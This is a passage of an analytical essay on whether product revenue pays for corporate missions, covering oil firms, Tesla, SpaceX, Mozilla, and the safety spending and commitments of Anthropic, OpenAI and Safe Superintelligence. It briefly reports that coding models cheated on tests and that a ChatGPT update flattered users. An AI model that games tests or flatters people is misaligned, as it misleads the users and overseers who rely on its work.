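The company has the same customers and running costs in both columns, and the same mission spending if investors agree to pay. In the right-hand column, however, investors fund the mission and a quarter of the reinvestment, and they can stop doing so. Someone who looked only at the mission budget would miss this and conclude that the product was funding the mission in both cases.

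### Evidence from the oil price crash

A simple test of whether one business pays for another is what happens to the second when the first suddenly loses money. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, applied this test to 1986, when the oil price roughly halved within months. He studied 26 oil companies that also owned a total of 40 unrelated businesses. Cheaper oil did not make these businesses worse prospects, so if the companies invested less in them, the likely reason was that oil was bringing in less cash.

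The companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses relative to the median for the same industries, mostly in businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before. Chevron, for example, reduced its 1986 investment budget by about 30% because of the oil price and said it would spread the cuts across all its operations.

Lamont's results are a bad sign for any mission that depends on a subsidy, but other economists have disputed them. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, re-examined the same companies and found that most had plenty of cash and few behaved as if they were short of it. He concluded that oil income had not significantly affected investment in the other businesses. Managers may instead have cut investment because they had lost faith in diversification. Exxon had sold its office-machines business in 1985, before the crash, and Mobil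 sold the Montgomery Ward department stores in 1988.

Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales found in 1997 that investment followed income most closely in companies that seemed to have the least trouble raising money. Their finding raises a related objection to the many studies that treat a link between a company's income and its investment as a sign that it can't raise money elsewhere.

The pattern appears in larger samples. Hyun-Han Shin and René Stulz found that investment in the smallest division of a diversified company depends significantly on how much cash the other divisions earn. They found no sign that these companies give more money to the divisions with better opportunities. They suggested that each division's share of the budget tends to stay the same, so a small division's budget grows when the company does well and shrinks when it does badly. A mission funded this way would keep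 its budget in an ordinary year, whatever its merits, and lose some of it in a bad one.

Unexpected profits don't reliably help either. *The Allocation of Free Cash Flow* (Harford and Haushalter, 1998) examines the brief jump in the oil price at the start of the Gulf crisis in 1990, which gave oil producers extra cash without giving them better projects. Most of them spent it on expansion, but companies varied a lot, and those whose managers owned more of the shares spent less of it that way.

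These studies compare businesses that all exist to make money. A mission that makes no money would probably be easier to cut, unless someone with power over the budget cared about it.

### Tesla's sports car

In *The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan*, Musk (2006) said the electric car maker Tesla would sell an expensive sports car, the Roadster, to pay for a cheaper car, then use the money from that to pay for one cheaper still. Tesla would put all its free cash flow into research, and he told buyers of the $89,000 Roadster that they were "helping pay for development of the low cost family car". The plan's purpose was to speed up the move from fossil fuels to solar electricity, and Tesla would also offer its customers solar power.

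Tesla made all the cars in Musk's plan. It began selling the Roadster in 2008 and sold about 2,450 of them. The Model S went on sale in 2012 at about $57,000, although Musk had suggested roughly half the price of the Roadster, or about $45,000. The Model 3 followed in 2017 at an advertised price of $35,000, but Tesla sold few at that price. Tesla also bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016. InsideEVs' *Revisiting "The Secret Tesla Motors Master Plan (just between you and me)"* credited Tesla with three of the plan's four steps by about 2013. That was generous, since the Model 3 was still four years away and the Model S was hardly affordable.

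But the Roadster did not pay for the Model S. From 2009 to 2011, Tesla made about $102 million in gross profit, including what it earned by supplying parts to other carmakers. It spent $321 million on research and development in those years, not counting a factory or sales staff. Outside investors and lenders covered the difference. Daimler bought a stake for $50 million in 2009, the US Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million, and Tesla raised $226 million by going public in 2010.

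The same thing happened with the Model 3. In 2016, as Tesla prepared to build the car, its gross profit was $1.6 billion, but it spent $1.4 billion on selling and administration and another $0.8 billion on research. Customers helped by paying in advance. The World Economic Forum (2016) described thousands of people queuing, some camping overnight, to leave deposits. At $1,000 each, the 325,000 reservations Tesla received in the first week would have brought in $325 million, in a period when it was raising billions from investors and lenders.

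By the end of 2019 Tesla had accumulated losses of about $6 billion. It made its first annual profit, $721 million, in 2020. It would have lost money that year without the $1.6 billion it earned by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that had not met emissions rules.

The Roadster probably did help fund the later cars indirectly, by showing that people would buy an electric car. Without it, Daimler and the Department of Energy might not have invested. Evidence on drug companies similarly suggests that the prospect of revenue matters more than the revenue itself. But this is not how Musk's 2006 plan was meant to work, and it works only if the next step also looks likely to make money.

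Tesla has since changed its mission, expanding it in 2016 from sustainable transport to sustainable energy. Musk replaced this with "sustainable abundance" in 2025 and then with "amazing abundance", a phrase broad enough to cover self-driving taxis and humanoid robots as well as cars. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Tesla had dropped a car planned to cost about $25,000. Musk denied the report, but that October he called a conventional car at that price pointless. In January 2026 he said Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X and use the space to build robots.

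The 2006 plan also disappeared from Tesla's website for a time. In April 2024 Tesla told investors that Musk's plans were the basis of its whole strategy, but by August the 2006 plan and every blog post from before 2019 were gone, according to Fortune (2024).

### Starlink and Mars

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is a stronger example of a company funding its mission from its products. In Seattle in January 2015, Musk introduced its plan for internet satellites and said the revenue was meant to help pay for a city on Mars. The service, Starlink, opened to customers in 2020 and is now very profitable.

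SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its June flotation, provides figures for estimating how much money Starlink had left over. The table subtracts each division's capital spending from its adjusted EBITDA, which is roughly its cash earnings before interest and tax.

| 2025 | Starlink and related services | Rockets | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
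| Adjusted EBITDA | $7.2 billion | $0.7 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| Capital spending | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Left over | $3.0 billion | −$3.2 billion | −$14.0 billion |

Starlink's surplus of $3.0 billion almost covered the rocket division's shortfall of $3.2 billion. That shortfall is largely due to Starship, the very large rocket SpaceX would need to reach Mars, which took $3.0 billion of research spending in 2025. Starlink did subsidize Starship, but it is less clear how much of the subsidy was for Mars, because Starship also has commercial uses. SpaceX designed its next generation of Starlink satellites to launch on Starship, and *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) shows a picture taken from one of them just after Starship released it.

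The AI column shows the former xAI, whose investors and lenders had to cover its losses until SpaceX absorbed it. AI now competes with Mars for the same money and gets far more of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX put $15.8 billion of its $18.4 billion of capital spending into AI and $1.2 billion into rockets, according to ICT Business. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that total capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter, when Starlink and related services made an operating profit of $2.4 billion. Boucher reports that SpaceX expects to spend $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter. That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, more than the $74 billion SpaceX expected to keep from its flotation.

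SpaceX told investors it would spend the money from its IPO on AI computing, rockets and launch sites, and satellites, and did not mention Mars among these uses. It listed carrying passengers and cargo to Mars under "future markets", with space tourism and asteroid mining, and warned that the Mars transport business does not exist today. It estimated its possible markets at $28.5 trillion a year, including $26.5 trillion in AI.

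In February 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, which Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* called a significant shift. Not long before, he had said SpaceX would send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. He now expects the first Mars flights in five to seven years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. SpaceX's mission still includes making life "multiplanetary", but it now also includes understanding the universe, which was xAI's mission.

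Musk argues in his defence that the Moon and AI will both help SpaceX reach Mars. SpaceX says in its filing that a lunar base would be a stepping stone, and that it could build solar-powered AI data centres in orbit. If these make as much money as he hopes, SpaceX could afford Mars sooner than with Starlink alone. AI already brings in more revenue than Starlink and related services, $7.6 billion against $5.3 billion in the third quarter. About half of the AI revenue may come from Anthropic, which has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice.

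The board has also given Musk a personal incentive to settle Mars. He will receive a billion shares, worth $135 billion at the expected flotation price, only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people there. But he can already vote those shares, and he owns about 4.8 billion others, worth more than $640 billion at the same price, which gain value from anything that makes SpaceX more profitable. He controls about 82% of the votes, so other shareholders could not stop him from spending the surplus on Mars. Many already dislike his spending on AI, which Fortune (2026) reported was one reason the shares had lost about half their value by August.

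### Google pays for Firefox

Mozilla, a company owned by a nonprofit foundation, makes the Firefox web browser. Its mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone. Its situation is close to the one James described. It gets most of its money from search engines that pay to be the default in Firefox, and spends most of it on the browser, which would be hard to fund otherwise.

| | Total revenue | Royalties, nearly all from search engines | Share |
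|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $67 million | $62 million | 92% |
| 2012 | $311 million | $305 million | 98% |
| 2018 | $451 million | $430 million | 95% |
| 2023 | $653 million | $495 million | 76% |

These figures come from Mozilla's annual accounts. Google has paid most of the royalties in every year shown. In 2023, the royalties comfortably covered the roughly $260 million Mozilla spent on software development, and over the years Mozilla has saved more than $1 billion. The share has fallen recently partly because of subscriptions and advertising, but also because of income from those savings.

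Mozilla has tried many times to find other income. It developed a phone operating system, Firefox OS, and stopped selling it on phones in 2015. It bought Pocket, an app for saving articles, in 2017 and closed it in 2025. It sells a monthly VPN subscription, and in 2024 it bought Anonym, a company that measures how well ads work while protecting people's privacy. All of these have brought in far less than Google pays.

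Mozilla's boldest attempt to change who paid it came in 2014, when it replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in the United States. Revenue rose sharply, but users disliked the change. Mozilla says some switched back to Google and others stopped using Firefox. In 2017 it ended the deal for its users' sake and returned to Google, which it could do because Google was also willing to pay to be the default.

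Mozilla was in a much weaker position in 2025, when the US Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to ban all Google payments for default placement. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in Google's defence that Firefox brought in about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google, according to *Mozilla Firefox could be collateral damage in Google's antitrust battle*. That would mean Google supplied about three quarters of Mozilla's total revenue. In a brief to the court, Mozilla called the proposed ban an "existential threat" that would eliminate about 85% of its American revenue.

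Mozilla, which exists partly to promote competition on the internet, argued against a measure intended to increase competition in search. Resource dependence theory would predict this. But Mozilla also had a serious argument, because losing Firefox would have reduced competition too. PPC Land reported that Firefox is one of the few alternatives to browsers from Google, Microsoft and Apple, and that Mozilla has no operating system or devices to support it. Mehta allowed the payments to continue, partly because ending them would have hurt companies like Mozilla.

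The money arrived, but it has not produced what Mozilla hoped for. Firefox had about 30% of the browser market around 2010 and has less than 3% today. Fortune (2024) noted that critics might say Mozilla had done too little with Google's money to make Firefox stand out. Google, which Mozilla depended on for funding, also did the most damage to Mozilla's mission. Its Chrome browser took many of Firefox's users, and Google could promote Chrome on the world's most visited website.

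### What decided whether the money arrived

Mozilla received enough money for its mission because a browser costs only a few hundred million dollars a year, and Google was willing to pay more than that. BioNTech was in a similar position after the pandemic, since its vaccine had earned many times the cost of its cancer research. A city on Mars would cost far more than Starlink earns, though nobody knows how much more.

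Tesla did not need a surplus from its first cars because investors funded the cheaper ones, expecting to profit from them. Starship has benefited from the same expectation, since SpaceX can use it to launch satellites. Investors have little reason to pay for the parts of a mission that nobody will buy, such as houses on Mars for people who can't afford the journey. Those parts need a surplus and somebody in charge who will protect it.

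A successful company can also find other uses for the money. While Starlink was small, developing Starship was the obvious way for SpaceX to use its cash. Once SpaceX owned an AI business, it could instead spend that cash on data centres, which were already attracting paying customers. Mozilla has had fewer such temptations because its owner is a nonprofit with no shareholders to pay.

The form of the promise also matters. Musk promised to fund Mars and Tesla's later cars with what was left after other costs. Google at least promised its foundation a fixed share of its profits, though how much it gave depends on how one counts. Suppose the company in the earlier example had promised 1% of its revenue to its mission. It would owe the mission 1 whether its rivals forced it to reinvest 10 or 20. If it had promised whatever was left over, the mission would get 5 in the first case and nothing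 in the second.

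## What do AI developers say their revenue will pay for?

AI developers have mostly promised to fund their missions from whatever they can spare. Anthropic says revenue makes safety research possible. OpenAI says its success will enrich a charitable foundation. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller laboratory, decided at its founding not to sell products. None of the three has pledged a fixed share of its revenue to safety.

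### Anthropic and the cost of large models

In 2023, Anthropic argued that safety research needs the largest models, and that the field needed an institution that could work with them and also put safety first. It did not mention revenue in that argument. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

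That September, Anthropic added revenue to the argument in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes an independent body that can elect part of the company's board. Anthropic wrote that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success greatly helps to pay for them. By January 2026, Askell and colleagues were making the stronger claim that commercial success is central to the mission.

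Safety research and commercial products can share the cost of a model, so a company can do valuable safety research without a large surplus, as long as somebody pays for the model. Suppose a model costs 100 to train and a set of safety experiments on it costs 3. A charity that wanted to run the same experiments on its own model would need 103, while a company that was going to train the model anyway would need only 3 more.

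This reasoning holds only if researchers need to be inside the company. Anthropic argued that they do, because some research involves changing a model or studying its internal workings, which customer access does not allow. But outside researchers can now do much of this work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, although these are usually less capable than the best private ones.

The example also leaves out any harm from building the model. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. If adding another company at the frontier makes its rivals hurry, the example's cost of 3 for the experiments is too low, and most of the uncounted harm falls on people outside the company.

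### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 they set up a for-profit arm because they expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Under the 2025 reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

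The OpenAI Foundation's shares pay for philanthropy, so OpenAI's own safety research still has to compete for money inside the business. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment has no deadline, and much of it is for health.

The Foundation has started slowly. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, and in March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is less than 1% of the $130 billion its shares were worth at the reorganisation, and at that rate the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be $6.5 billion, but it has filed its taxes as a public charity and so doesn't have to meet that requirement. A new foundation needs time to hire people and find good projects, so its spending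 in a few years will be a fairer test.

### Safe Superintelligence and the decision not to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and that its business model left it "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By spring 2025, investors had put in about $3 billion.

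Sutskever said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025 that his company might have raised enough money. He argued that larger companies raise far more but spend much of it on running models for customers, sales staff and product features, so the gap in research money is smaller than it seems. If he is right, AI developers spend a good part of their revenue on earning it. He also said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, partly because it could take a long time and partly because people may need to see powerful AI in use.

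Investors in Safe Superintelligence presumably expect it to make a lot of money eventually. Avoiding products postpones commercial pressure for as long as those investors are patient.

### Which parts bind anyone

| | What binds the company | What it only intends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit purpose | To use commercial success for safety research |
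| OpenAI | The Foundation owns its shares | To spend $25 billion on health and AI resilience |
| Safe Superintelligence | Nothing it has made public | To sell nothing before it has built superintelligence |

Anthropic says its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This legal duty is vague and does not require them to spend any particular amount on safety. A board could double the safety budget or halve it and, in either case, argue that it had balanced these interests.

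### Anthropic's and OpenAI's results

Anthropic's accounts give the best evidence on whether an AI developer has a surplus.

| 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The figures come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, with the first-quarter figures calculated from its half-year totals. Companies normally count model training costs as an expense, so operating profit roughly measures surplus, but it leaves out most spending on new data centres.

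Anthropic mainly blamed the latest loss on $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter, so it committed more than its entire surplus to charity. The charges are not cash, though. Other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller share of the company.

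Competition is reducing Anthropic's profit margin. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that lower prices and discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, the operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, although profit rose slightly because revenue grew so much.

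Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion of expected payments not included in that total. Rijo describes the commitments as covering about two decades. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $895.4 billion is about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

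These contracts should save money by replacing expensive short-term capacity, and Anthropic may easily outgrow them if its revenue keeps rising. But it will owe most of the money whether or not customers keep coming. If revenue disappoints, managers will have to cut costs they can still control, which include research. The oil companies that cut their unrelated businesses in 1986 may have been in a similar position.

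OpenAI is further from having a surplus. The Next Web reported that it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its costs on that measure were about $21 billion, so revenue covered less than half, and investors and lenders had to cover the rest.

### When investors pay for the research

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows AI, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its cash flow was also positive, at $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. At 4% interest, $131 billion would earn about $5 billion a year. Anthropic plans to spend the cash on other things, mostly computing power, but it could afford more safety research than its operating profit alone would allow.

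For both companies, the claim that revenue pays for safety is therefore more accurate if it means that revenue attracts investors, whose money pays for much of the research. Similarly, the prospect of sales raised more money for drug companies' and Tesla's next products than past sales did.

Investors expect to get their money back, so they have much more reason to fund research that improves a product than research that might delay one. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its shares. A discount would make fundraising more expensive. A company that investors value at $1 trillion has to sell 8% of itself to raise $80 billion, but almost 9% if they value it at 10% less because they distrust its mission.

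Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that some of the company's choices might conflict with its purely commercial interests and that it would be open about them. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so the document may understate what Anthropic's leaders would do for safety. But shareholders who relied on it could reasonably feel misled if those costs turned out to be large.

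Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals otherwise. Investors who accepted that argument funded Anthropic to move fast, so a safety team that wants to wait would be asking the company to give up the speed they invested in.

### How much goes on safety

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety, so outsiders have to estimate it from people, papers or computing power.

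The simplest method is to count people. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field for several years, counted organisation by organisation in 2025 and estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, including those at the large developers. Former employees sometimes supply better numbers for a single company. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, told *Fortune* in 2024 that its staff working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

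Headcounts leave out spending on computing power, which may exceed spending on salaries. They may also become less informative as AI does more of the work, because a team could spend ten times as much without growing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research.

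Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, but none on some approaches that academics were exploring. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues cited an estimate that 1–3% of all AI publications concern safety, and urged companies to spend at least a third of their research budgets on it. But companies keep much of their work private, especially work on making models more capable, so safety may take up a larger share of their papers than of their budgets.

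Only the developers know how they divide their computing power. The most specific figure any of them has offered comes from OpenAI's 2023 promise to give one safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of its spending goes to safety research, and a rough calculation shows how widely the percentage could vary. Suppose the company has 300 safety researchers who each cost $2 million a year, including shares. If it gives them computing power worth twice their pay, the total is $1.8 billion a year. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $70 billion a year, so safety research would be about 2.6% of them. If the computing power is worth ten times their pay, the total is $6.6 billion, or 9%.

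The estimates also depend on what counts as safety research. In 2023, Anthropic divided its alignment research into "alignment capabilities", which develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. It acknowledged that alignment capabilities research is often economically valuable. Most training of a commercial model could qualify as this kind of research, since customers also want a helpful and honest model. Counting only alignment science would give a much smaller figure, but it would leave out methods that may prevent harm.

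The dispute is hard to settle because one project can serve both commercial and safety purposes. Some coding models learned to cheat on tests by writing programs that passed without doing the job. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it advertised that the new models were 65% less likely to do this than an earlier one. Both programmers and researchers who worry about AI deceiving people wanted this improvement.

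### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the $965 billion valuation Fortune reported in June, the shares would be worth about $48 billion.

The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% that its value rises above a set baseline. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the 50% rises compound.

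| Anthropic's value | Fund's share | Value of the fund's shares | Value of all other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 trillion | 5% | $50 billion | $950 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 7% | $105 billion | $1,395 billion |
| $2.25 trillion | 9% | $203 billion | $2,048 billion |

The fund would receive 11% of the first $500 billion of growth and 13% of the next $750 billion. This is more generous than Google's promise of about 1%, and other shareholders give up the extra shares only once they are much richer. But the board doesn't have to add the extra shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it could decide that Anthropic needs every share to pay for data centres and leave the fund at 5%.

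Anthropic also controls the fund through its legal form, a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The company chose this over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving. That could be useful if, for example, the fund decides to give money directly to workers whose jobs AI has replaced. But a charity has to keep using its assets for charitable purposes, while the owner of a limited liability company can usually rewrite its rules or close it and take the assets back. Anthropic could prevent this by binding itself in the fund's governing documents. It has already ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

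Nobody outside Anthropic receives anything until the fund sells its shares or gives them away. A company that holds its own shares through a subsidiary has only set them aside. This is closer to Google's arrangement with Google.org than to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns its stake. The fund may turn out better than Google.org because its shares will gain value as the company grows, but it is less independent than the OpenAI Foundation.

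Anthropic's seven co-founders have also all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of the employees take part in the programme that matches donations of shares. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company's estimate that these commitments and the fund will together devote roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The fund accounts for 5%, so most of the total depends on individuals. A pledge to give away one's wealth usually has no legal force, but the matching programme has already cost Anthropic $2.0 billion in one quarter.

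These donations could matter more to independent safety research than anything in the company's budget. At the June valuation, 20% of the shares would be worth $193 billion. If donors gave a tenth of that to outside safety researchers, the field would get about $19 billion, whereas it has received perhaps a few hundred million dollars a year from philanthropists. The recipients would then depend on people whose fortunes came from one AI developer, and might hesitate to criticise it. Resource dependence theory would predict some hesitation even if no donor asked for it.

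### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic said in the same announcement that it keeps its safety research in-house, along with biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits, rather than handing it to the fund, because safety research has "for-profit value" as well as public benefits. If safety research does have commercial value, commercial pressure should protect much of the safety budget, because a company that cut it would lose sales.

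In 2024, Menlo Ventures, a fund that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 managers who buy technology for American companies. The most common reason companies gave for switching AI models was security and safety, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. But companies buying software often use "security and safety" to mean the protection of their own data. The survey does not show that these customers would pay more for a model that was less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

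Consumers have sometimes preferred the less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt something was off, but that users in its trials seemed to like the new version. It withdrew the update within days, after widespread complaints. That August it replaced the model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

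Large buyers don't always punish failures. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted praise of Hitler. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for four AI developers, including xAI.

In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the department could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

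The public responded favourably, and within days Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but demand for its coding tools probably explains most of that growth. The episode therefore shows only that a company growing this fast could afford to refuse.

In older industries, customers seem to pay for safety mainly when they can see it and benefit from it themselves. From 1974 to 1976, General Motors offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars, and only about 10,000 buyers took them. Carmakers advertised safety much more after governments published crash-test results and required airbags. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that a serious crash cost an American airline about 1% of its market value on average, far less than the harm the crash did.

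Car buyers and air passengers have their own lives at stake, but an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the company responsible. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate over the costs and benefits of dealing with a company, but the general public has no contract through which to pay for safety or charge for harm. It gave this as a reason for creating the trust.

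Both of Anthropic's arguments can be true, because they apply to different research. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't cheat on tests, leak their data or obey instructions hidden in a malicious email. They have much less reason to pay for work on whether a future model might deceive its developers. This second kind of research has no obvious source of money in Anthropic's announcement. The company keeps research in-house because the research has commercial value, and the examples it gave for the fund were donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers. The fund could pay for unprofitable safety research, in or outside the company, but Anthropic has not said that it will.

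The gap would matter most if AI turned out to be very hard to make safe. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to sound the alarm. Finding such evidence would strengthen the case for Anthropic to stop selling its main product.

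## Which of their commitments have AI developers kept?

Anthropic has said that if AI proves too hard to make safe, its job will be to sound the alarm. In September 2023 it also committed to pause work on more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

AI developers have made several promises specific enough for outsiders to check, and they have mostly dropped the ones that became expensive. Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use is a partial exception.

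### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over the four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was folding the team into its other research.

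Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* (2024) that it never received close to 20%, and that its share came through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1–2% in 2026, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

OpenAI never told the team how to count the 20%. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. One of Fortune's sources said the promise could have meant 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or 1 or 2 units a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. A share of 1–2% fits only the last interpretation, and OpenAI closed the team before the end of its first year. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by giving the computing power to the researchers who took over the work, but it has published nothing showing that it did.

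Chips were very scarce at the time. ChatGPT was growing so fast that in November 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting new paying subscribers for about a month. Any chip the safety team used could otherwise have served customers or trained the next model.

Altman replied to Leike's post that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, he told *The New Yorker* that he felt out of step with much traditional thinking about AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones. These views may explain his priorities, but not why OpenAI announced a number and then didn't deliver it.

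Philip Morris's targets for 2025 were easier to check because the company reports how many cigarettes it ships. OpenAI does not publish how it divides its computing power, so the public learned about the split only because people left the company and talked.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Claude

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he considered advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI and found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the next month it began showing them to US users of the free version and the cheapest subscription.

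OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days. In December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate was $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion rate, about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, is probably the better guide to an ordinary month.

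Altman's remark was an opinion about a business model, which is weaker than a promise. Still, advertising was not a last resort in the ordinary sense, because in the month the ads started, OpenAI also announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would invest $110 billion in it. The pressure to sell more ads has probably grown since then. OpenAI's revenue did not grow between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

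OpenAI says advertising helps it offer a free version of ChatGPT to more than a billion people a week, and Zuckerberg defends ads on Facebook the same way. It has promised that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, which resembles Google's 2004 promise to keep ads separate from search results. Like WhatsApp, OpenAI was once wary of advertising altogether and now promises only to limit it.

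A few days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude. It then bought two Super Bowl commercials to publicise the promise, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Altman called the commercials dishonest because they showed a chatbot inserting ads into its advice, which OpenAI had ruled out. He also said that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

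Anthropic has kept this promise for ten months, and it has cost very little. Even at the Cyber Monday rate, OpenAI earns roughly $3 a year in advertising for each weekly user. If Claude had 100 million free users and Anthropic earned as much from each, ads would bring in $300 million a year, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The share is small because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, some of which may also prefer a supplier that doesn't sell ads. Keeping the promise would be a better test of Anthropic's commitment if the company came to depend on consumers who won't pay.

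### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

American nonprofits must describe their mission every year in a public tax filing. In its filing for 2016, OpenAI repeated its founders' statement that it had no need for a financial return, and said it wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, help the world build safe AI, and share its plans and capabilities openly. By its filing for 2018, OpenAI had removed the passage about sharing. As late as its filing for 2023, it still described AI that "safely benefits humanity" and said it had no need for a financial return.

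In its filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, without mentioning safety or financial return.

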